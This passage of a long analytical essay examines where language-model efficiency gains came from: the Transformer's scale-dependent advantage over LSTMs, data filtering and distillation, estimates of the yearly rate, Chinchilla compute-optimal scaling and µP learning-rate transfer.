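Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the pace of progress from published results. They gathered 231 language models with scores on standard collections of English text. They began with a formula in which the loss *L* falls as a model gets more weights (*N*) and more training tokens (*D*):

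*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as a steady yearly increase in *N* and *D*, so a model from 2020 performs as if it were larger and had more data than it did. They estimated the rate of increase by fitting the formula to the scores. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

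Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Over nine years, the halving times at the ends of the interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period and contributed more to performance than algorithms did.

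More importantly for the armchair-insight model, the formula can't show whether the gain came from many ideas or a few, because it treats progress as a function of time. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time. These fitted the data almost as well, so the data were also compatible with a few ideas that became more valuable as models grew.

The newest models also tended to be the largest and to come from the best laboratories, so the effects of time, scale and skill are hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

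Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer itself contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total.

### Looking for the gain in small experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They built a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3.

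| Newer component | Older equivalent | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.87 |
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Encoding from the 2017 paper | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GELU activation | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Schedule from the 2017 paper | Under 1.05 |

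Even these modest figures exaggerate the gains. If the separate gains multiplied, a model with four components reverted to older versions would be 3.43 times less efficient than the modern one. When Gundlach and colleagues trained such a model, it was only 1.33 times less efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts were not designed for it. Testing a modern model with one part swapped for an older version therefore overstates how much that part contributed to progress.

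They also trained an LSTM as people would have built it before 2017, and the modern Transformer was 6.28 times more efficient. Published estimates put the gain from better data at a factor of about 3, from better ways of splitting text into tokens at 1.6, and from mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many parts and use only a few of them for each token, at 2. Together, these gains multiply to about 60, leaving a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

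### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million, and the researchers put the same effort into tuning the learning rate for both. These runs produced the gains mentioned earlier, 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

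If the gain follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to the Transformer's training compute raised to some fixed exponent *s*, these two points determine *s*:

*s* = ln(26/6.3) / ln(3 × 10^16 / 10^15) = 1.42/3.40 ≈ 0.42

Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by 10^0.42, or about 2.6. Going from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP takes eight such increases, which would raise the gain from 6.3 to nearly 14,000.

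Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to many training runs. Their totals include the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Without that factor, the totals imply an approximately 8,000-fold gain at 10^23 FLOP and an exponent of 0.41. The slopes are nearly the same, but their curve starts lower.

The gain's exponent of 0.42 depends on how fast each architecture improves with compute. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and Gundlach and colleagues put this at 1.9. The rest of the Transformer's loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.094, so ten times as much compute removes about 20% of it. For the gain to grow with an exponent of 0.42, the LSTM's exponent must be about 0.066, so ten times as much compute removes only 14%. The LSTM therefore needs an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to match it as the Transformer improves.

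The modern Transformer and the version with four older components improved with scale at almost the same rate, as did Transformers trained with AdamW and with ordinary gradient descent. Those innovations therefore seem to give about the same gain at every scale tested. The only other strongly scale-dependent change in the accounting is the 2022 switch to a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its gain from published formulas instead of measuring it.

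| Source of the gain over an LSTM | At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | At 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a 2017-style Transformer | 725 | 846 |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | Nearly 10 |
| Everything else in the accounting | 2.6 | About 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 21,400 |

The 2023 total of 6,930 is within about a factor of three of the 22,000-fold estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer makes up about three quarters of that total. In their version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gundlach and colleagues keep the same total and attribute close to 90% of it to the two scale-dependent changes.

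This also means that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Suppose a company invents nothing new and trains the same design with more compute each year. The efficiency of its models still grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, by the calculation of Gundlach and colleagues. It doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

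### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI's newsletter describes going from these experiments to 10^23 FLOP as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The Transformer runs went up to about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. To match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, an LSTM that is 26 times less efficient would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. That is more than any of the LSTM runs used, so the 26-fold figure seems to depend partly on extending the LSTM's curve beyond the data.

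Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the true gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP were 20 instead of 26, the same calculation would give a gain of about 3,300 at 10^23 FLOP. If it were 33, the result would be about 50,000.

Estimates closer to the measured range suggest the curve may be too steep. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at about 91-fold for the largest models of 2017. OpenAI had found a 61-fold advantage over an older translation model, and Jack Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. The line through the two points above gives about 290-fold at 10^19 FLOP. Later refinements to the Transformer account for some of that advantage, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

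The experiments may also underestimate the LSTM. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at scale, whereas the field spent years learning to train Transformers. Turning off dropout was enough to lower the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million weights from 6.5 to 5.9 in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers or even change the slope. Similarly, many researchers thought ordinary gradient descent was hopeless for Transformers until somebody found settings that made it work reasonably well.

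Other choices in the experiments probably make the Transformer's advantage look too small. The sequences were only 128 tokens long, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may do relatively better on texts of more than a thousand tokens, where an LSTM has to carry information much further.

The two totals agree within a factor of three, but this also doesn't confirm any of the individual factors, because their values are too uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to later work in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale too. One estimate is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP, and another is twentyfold at 10^20. Replacing the factor of 2 in the accounting with 7 would raise the 2023 total to about 24,000, slightly more than the estimate it was meant to explain.

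Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI has estimated that the first reasoning models brought about as much improvement as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen innovations from recent Chinese models that the experiments did not cover. One of the MIT researchers replied that they were trying to explain an estimate that ended in the first half of 2023, so later inventions were outside their scope.

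The essay itself raises the more awkward objection that techniques for handling long texts must account for some of the progress before 2023, but are missing from an accounting that already explains nearly all of it. The essay's author suspects that minor errors elsewhere make up the difference, but still accepts the main finding. The essay roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

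The exact totals are therefore of little use. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more likely to be right, since a 2021 study of speech recognition also found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs. But a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference in how performance improved with more data, even for models that combined the two architectures.

### The idea and the compute behind it

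If the accounting is even roughly right, it supports the armchair-insight model in one respect. Most of the gain in pre-training came from very few ideas, and the largest began when a few people reasoned that recurrence was unnecessary. That idea contributed more than years of work on activation functions and learning-rate schedules. A defender of the model could argue that cleverer researchers would have more such ideas, and that a few more would be enough to transform the field.

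However, the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at the scale of a small test. At 10^15 FLOP, the 2017-style Transformer was 4.7 times more efficient than the LSTM, compared with 725 times at the frontier of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, less than a quarter of the later gain was present at 10^15 FLOP, and the rest appeared only as companies used more compute. According to Forethought, if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain by 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold.

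The argument for the Transformer also did not predict the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Its inventors wanted training to run in parallel, which saves time but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it contributes nothing to a gain measured in FLOP. They did expect better accuracy, but "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) did not predict that this advantage would keep growing with scale. There was little theoretical reason to expect that it would. As Gundlach and colleagues note, theorists mostly thought that the rate of improvement depended on the training data, and a 2017 experiment had found no difference in that rate between the LSTM and another recurrent design.

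The mathematics would not have stopped a cleverer person from inventing the Transformer much earlier, but a lack of evidence for its advantage might have. If the line through the two measured points is extended downwards, it reaches a gain of 1 at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. That extrapolation is shaky too, although Ho and colleagues also cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scales. A good 1997 workstation could do roughly 10^13 operations in a day, so someone who used one to test a Transformer on ordinary text would probably have seen no advantage and might well have dropped the idea.

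Forethought concludes that recognising a scale-dependent idea takes less research taste as compute grows, because the idea stands out more clearly from a well-tuned rival. This counts against the model's third premise. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and nobody could have missed the gain. In the *c*/*p* calculation, bigger tests cost more but make it easier to see which ideas work. On this account, the field could recognise better ideas over time without its researchers becoming more intelligent.

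But recognising this kind of idea doesn't always take a big computer. A single small run shows only a modest gain, but runs at several sizes can show that the gain grows with size. On a chip that does 10^15 operations a second, the smaller Transformer run in the worked example would take one second and the larger one half a minute, while an LSTM that matched the larger one would take about a quarter of an hour. Somebody who thought of comparing the slopes could have found a strong hint with very little compute, although only larger runs could show whether the trend would continue. This suggests that intelligence can help in choosing experiments, which is still quite different from armchair insight because the experiments have to be run.

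A theory that predicted the slope of an untested architecture would change this, because whoever had it could identify the next Transformer before anyone trained it. They would gain far more from that than from perfecting the small improvements. Nobody has such a theory yet, and eight years after the Transformer appeared, the MIT group still had to train a series of LSTMs to measure the difference.

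## GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b: gains that came from data

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer can't explain why gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI made free to download in August 2025, outperforms GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Both are Transformers, and both took about the same amount of compute to train. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. gpt-oss-20b scores 80.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.3% at its highest, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

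### What changed between the two models

The larger model in the same release, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train, and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. At about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, which is typical of large training runs, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The usual rule of thumb gives about the same figure for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

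OpenAI used this compute very differently in the two models. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion weights for each token, so the same budget would have covered about 14 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. (The model card gives the token count only as "trillions".) The training text focused on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI also used newer components such as SwiGLU, and trained the model with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers.

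To convert the difference in scores into a rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. This trend indicates how much more compute the older recipe would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimated gain is 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years. This estimate covers the whole recipe and doesn't separate the effects of its parts. But the usual estimate for the gain from mixture-of-experts models is a factor of about 2, and the newer components add little, so most of the gain must have come from the data, the balance between model size and data, and the reasoning training.

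### Filtering, mixing and rewriting text

The simplest way to improve training data is to remove bad text. The rules used to build C4, an early collection of web pages, identified each page's language and removed boilerplate and near-duplicates. Later projects trained small models to score pages for quality and kept only those that scored highest. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which reviews this history, lists a strong filter of this kind among the largest influences on results in DataComp-LM, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting data.

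Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens from different web collections. Across ten tests, the models averaged 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DataComp-LM's collection and 60.1 with Nvidia's own. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites these results and proposes an architectural change that raises the same average by less than this seven-point spread.

Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that heavily filtered collections will become too small as compute budgets grow. Developers can also change the mix of text, for example by including more books or code, or they can have a language model write new text, known as synthetic data.

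Synthetic data can help even when it contains no new facts. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), engineers at the Russian company Yandex had a model rewrite encyclopedia pages in different styles. A sentence about the founding of Saint Petersburg in 1703 became part of a guide's talk to tourists, an entry in the style of an old chronicle, and a question with its answer. A model trained on repeated copies of the original pages scored 59.5% on a test of facts from those pages. Adding the rewrites and questions raised the score by 6.9 percentage points.

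### Distillation and its uncounted compute

The small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 imitated text that it had written. Distillation can also use the probability that the larger model, the "teacher", gives to every possible word, which the smaller "student" learns to match. If *t*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *s*ᵢ is the student's, the loss is

*L* = −(sum over all words *i* of *t*ᵢ × ln *s*ᵢ)

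In ordinary training, *t*ᵢ is 1 for the word that actually appeared and 0 for all the others. A teacher's probabilities provide more information. Given "the beginning of a beautiful…", Google's language model BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life" as the next word and smaller ones to words such as "future" and "story". The student can learn from this one example that all these words fit.

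Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, used this method to train a student with 66 million weights from a version of BERT with 110 million. The student scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tasks, 97% of the teacher's 79.5. Training the student took about 90 hours on eight chips. Epoch AI describes this as 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but Sanh and colleagues compare it with RoBERTa, a later model that took 1,024 chips for a day. The reduction in compute relative to BERT was probably smaller.

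Even a correct figure would leave out the compute used for the teacher model. Producing a distilled model involves training the teacher, running it to generate outputs, and training the student, but published estimates usually include only the last. Generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as its whole pre-training budget, not counting the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated the data.

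Suppose an old model took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a student now matches it with 3 × 10^22 after learning from a teacher that took 10^25. The measured gain is 33-fold, although the total compute behind the student is ten times what the old model needed. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes some sense, since a company has usually trained the teacher anyway and can use it for many students. But Epoch AI points out that this gain isn't available at the frontier. A company whose best model took 10^25 FLOP can't distill that model into a better one for the same 10^25.

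Sanh and colleagues also initialized DistilBERT with weights copied from every second layer of its teacher, BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the score fell by 3.69 points, more than the gap between student and teacher. Removing the ordinary training objective, predicting the actual missing word, lowered it by only 0.31 points.

### How much progress is data progress?

Beren Millidge's 2025 essay argues that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress. His clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference mainly to larger datasets that match the tasks people care about. He also cites the revenues of Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply human-made training data and each took in around $1 billion a year. Millidge compares the newer models to children whose parents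 have coached them for an exam since birth, which implies that part of the measured gain is better preparation for the tests. He offers little quantitative evidence, but suggests testing this by training old and new architectures on both old and new data.

OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a September 2026 experiment that combined training recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold, so data contributed about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. Gains from scale-dependent innovations would be larger at the frontier, so data's share might be smaller there.

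Yandex's engineers found a similar split with a much larger model. They trained four versions on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used an older dataset and a standard architecture, and its average score was 63.0. Adding their new data raised the score to 67.0, then adding their new architecture raised it to 68.6, and adding their new hyperparameters raised it to 69.1. Data again contributed almost two thirds of the improvement, although adding it first, when there was most room to improve, may have increased its share.

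These results are compatible with the finding that the Transformer accounts for most of the gain since 2012. Both experiments began with Transformers and measured test scores, whereas the MIT group began with LSTMs and measured loss. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on the text used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues later revised the gain they can account for by 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and they list data selection among the possible causes. DataComp-LM claims a tenfold gain for its dataset, but most of the older web collections in the same study were within a factor of three of one another.

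In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides progress into five categories: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, optimisations for particular hardware, data, and changes, such as reasoning training, that he thinks efficiency figures don't capture. He checked his estimates against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they aren't measurements. But a large factor for data is plausible, since GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages.

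Byrnes also separates the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that algorithmic progress makes output of a given quality about three times cheaper each year. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them, which can then do work that used to require a large model.

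The main reply to Millidge is that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho therefore doubts that data explains everything, though he thinks it explains a lot. This is a good objection to the idea that distillation explains everything, but the studies' estimates still include the effects of filtering, better data mixes and expert-written examples.

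These effects are hard to separate, as one dispute shows. In a comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic of Byrnes noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test, using about a tenth of the compute and no distillation. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books, and much more news. He accepted that better hyperparameters or unpublished techniques could also explain the result.

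### Estimates of the yearly gain

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The highest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The weighted average of these rates is 60-fold per year, and the median is 16-fold. This "catch-up" progress measures how much less training compute later models need to match earlier ones, so it includes the benefits of distillation.

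| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Pre-training, 2012–2023, by loss | 2.1 | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023, by loss | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3 | – |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | One pair of models, by MMLU score | – | 2 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
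| MIRI, forecast for 2026 | Catch-up progress, including post-training | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large ones. Over five years, the range around Epoch AI's best guess runs from 32-fold to about 300-million-fold. The table therefore supports the claim that progress has been fast, but it can't show how much insight the progress required.

### Insight, labour and inheritance

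Distillation is close to an armchair insight. Somebody can work out on paper that a teacher model's probabilities contain more information than a single correct word, and confirm it with a small run. But the method is only as useful as the teacher. A cleverer researcher might have thought of it in 1995 but would have had no strong language model to distil.

Yandex's account shows what improving data involves day to day. Its engineers wanted to know why their model lacked certain facts, so they searched the web for pages that answered test questions and checked whether their dataset contained them. They had never collected 41% of these pages, and their own filters had removed another 24%. A larger model with 8 billion weights was better at recognising useful pages, but running it on everything would have taken more than 200,000 hours of chip time. They first used filters that needed less computation,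 then ran the large model on only about 5% of the pages. This cut the chip time by more than a factor of ten and kept about 95% of the relevant text.

Reasoning suggested running the cheap filters before the expensive ones, and simple arithmetic shows that this saves money. The engineers still had to measure how many good pages the cheap filters lost. Reasoning was less reliable for predicting which kinds of rewriting would help. Several methods worked in small experiments, but their gains became statistically insignificant at a larger scale or in combination with other methods. Even the methods the team kept stopped giving the expected gains in longer training runs. The engineers concluded that each useful fact made up too small a share of the larger dataset, and they recovered the gain by rewriting much more text. They could afford this for only about 30% of the factual pages.

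Most of this work depended on labour, compute and existing models. A large language model labelled several hundred thousand pages to train the filters, and human experts wrote and checked the test questions. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* argues that such projects should devote at least 80% of their development compute to data, citing reported 6- to 9-fold efficiency gains. If this is right, progress in data depends heavily on compute too, though little of that compute appears in the usual estimates.

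Data progress is therefore evidence against the third premise, that the pace of progress depends mainly on how intelligent researchers are. The central ideas are few and fairly simple, and much of the gain came from applying them to trillions of words. A defender of the model can reply that a far better reasoner might need fewer trials to choose the right text. That is possible, but AI systems could also speed up this work without such foresight, by labelling, rewriting and checking text more cheaply than people can.

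## Chinchilla and hyperparameter transfer: measurement against derivation

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on much more. The developer must also choose settings such as the learning rate, and can seldom afford to test several options at full size. In 2022 DeepMind worked out how to balance model size and data by fitting a formula to several hundred training runs. At about the same time, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI derived mathematically how the settings should change with network size. Both groups wanted to get one very expensive run right by doing much cheaper work first, so comparing them helps show how far reasoning can replace measurement.

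### The scaling laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as size, data and compute grew. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute^0.73 and the best amount of data as compute^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but less than double its training text.

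Other developers took this advice. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion weights and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per weight.

### Chinchilla's formula and its test

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways. First, they found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which gives a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula like the one behind the 22,000-fold estimate, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number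 of training tokens, with a constant *E* for the unavoidable loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The best model size grows as compute raised to a power, which the three methods put at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated the constants from DeepMind's plots:

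*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

These constants make it possible to compare ways of dividing Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP between *N* and *D*. At six FLOP per weight per token, the product of *N* and *D* is 9.6 × 10^22.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.991 |
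| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.082 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.032 | 0.200 | 2.050 |

The lowest loss comes at about 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens. The loss at 280 billion weights is only 0.019 higher, but a developer who split the budget well could have reached it with little more than half the compute. The gain depends on how lopsided the older model was, and it is 3.7-fold in the MIT accounting for 2023. A 20-billion-weight model would do about as well as a 280-billion-weight one and take a fourteenth as much compute to run. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers now often "overtrain" small models for this reason.

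Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. On a set of 62 varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Gopher did better on only four. Hoffmann and colleagues also switched from Adam to its successor AdamW and slightly changed the mix of data, so the better balance between weights and tokens may not explain the whole improvement. The forecast was still impressive, since the largest of the nine fixed budgets was about 1/190 of Gopher's.

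### What went wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 result was off because Kaplan's team had used one long learning-rate schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 set-up and then corrected it one step at a time. (The 2020 team's raw exponent was 0.88, which they had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size.)

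| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, made little difference. Counting the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, mattered much more. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out, which understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Their warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models.

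Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took Chinchilla's formula, left out the embedding weights (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), and considered only models in the 2020 size range. This gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. When they then trained five tiny models, changing how they counted the weights raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74.

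A more careful researcher might therefore have caught part of the mistake in 2020 without any new runs, by noticing how much of a small model's compute was missing from the count. That counts in favor of the armchair-insight model. However, Kaplan and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave out the embeddings, since doing so gave cleaner curves. Pearce and Song also started from Chinchilla's formula, which came from hundreds of runs.

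Theory could also have led to the right exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results about simpler systems which suggest that α and β might both be about 1/2. The best model size grows in proportion to compute^(β/(α+β)), so equal exponents imply that size and data should grow at the same rate. In 2020, someone who trusted this theory over the measurements would have given better advice than the experimenters did. But they would have been partly lucky, because the fitted exponents are well below 1/2. The theory also gives no values for *A* and *B*, so a developer couldn't have used it to choose between 2 tokens per weight and 200.

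### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The first two Chinchilla methods gave about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants from the third method implied about 70. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made the confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per weight.

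The second method is also flawed, because it treats the U-shaped curves as parabolas, which they only resemble. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate that this approximation led Meta to overstate the best number of tokens for its largest Llama 3 model by about 60%. They put the waste at 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million. The waste was small relative to the error because the loss changes slowly near the best split.

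Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fitted them at least as well as the standard one. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The recommendation to balance model size and data has held up well, but a good fit to small runs is weak evidence of a much larger model's performance. The same caution applies to the Transformer's extrapolated advantage over the LSTM.

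### Deriving the learning rate from the width

The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. In one simple image-recognition network, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width (the number of units in a layer) grew from 256 to 8,192. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to avoid this shift in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Their method, maximal update parametrisation or µP, grew out of earlier work by Yang and Hu on how infinitely wide networks learn.

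A hidden unit in a network of width *n* multiplies *n* inputs by *n* weights and adds up the results. The initial weights are random with a variance of 1/*n*, so each product is about 1/√*n* in size. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the total is about √*n* × 1/√*n* = 1 at any width.

Training breaks this pattern. An optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the input to that weight. The resulting changes tend to have the same sign, so they add up to about *n* × η instead of cancelling. To keep the change in the unit's output the same at every width, the learning rate for hidden layers has to shrink as the width grows:

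η(*n*) = η(small) × *n*(small)/*n*

If a learning rate of 0.0016 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.0001. Keeping it at 0.0016 would make each step change the larger network's units 16 times too much.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network creates a different problem, because the embeddings of a wide network then hardly learn. The embedding layer looks up one list of numbers for each token and doesn't add anything up, so its learning rate should stay the same. µP therefore has separate rules for different parts of the network.

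| Part of the network | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to 1/*n* | Proportional to 1/*n* |
| Output layer | Proportional to 1/*n*² | Proportional to 1/*n* |

µP also divides attention scores by *d* instead of √*d*. The argument for √*d* holds before training, but training makes queries and keys line up.

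### Tuning GPT-3 on a small copy

Yang and colleagues tested µP on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a smaller version with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, then used the best ones in the large model without further tuning. The search took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model once. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

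Yang and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and the µP model had to be trained with more precise arithmetic to stop it from breaking down. A smaller experiment on translation gives cleaner evidence that the rules matter. Settings from a quarter-width model worked well with µP, but training failed completely when the team copied them to a standard network.

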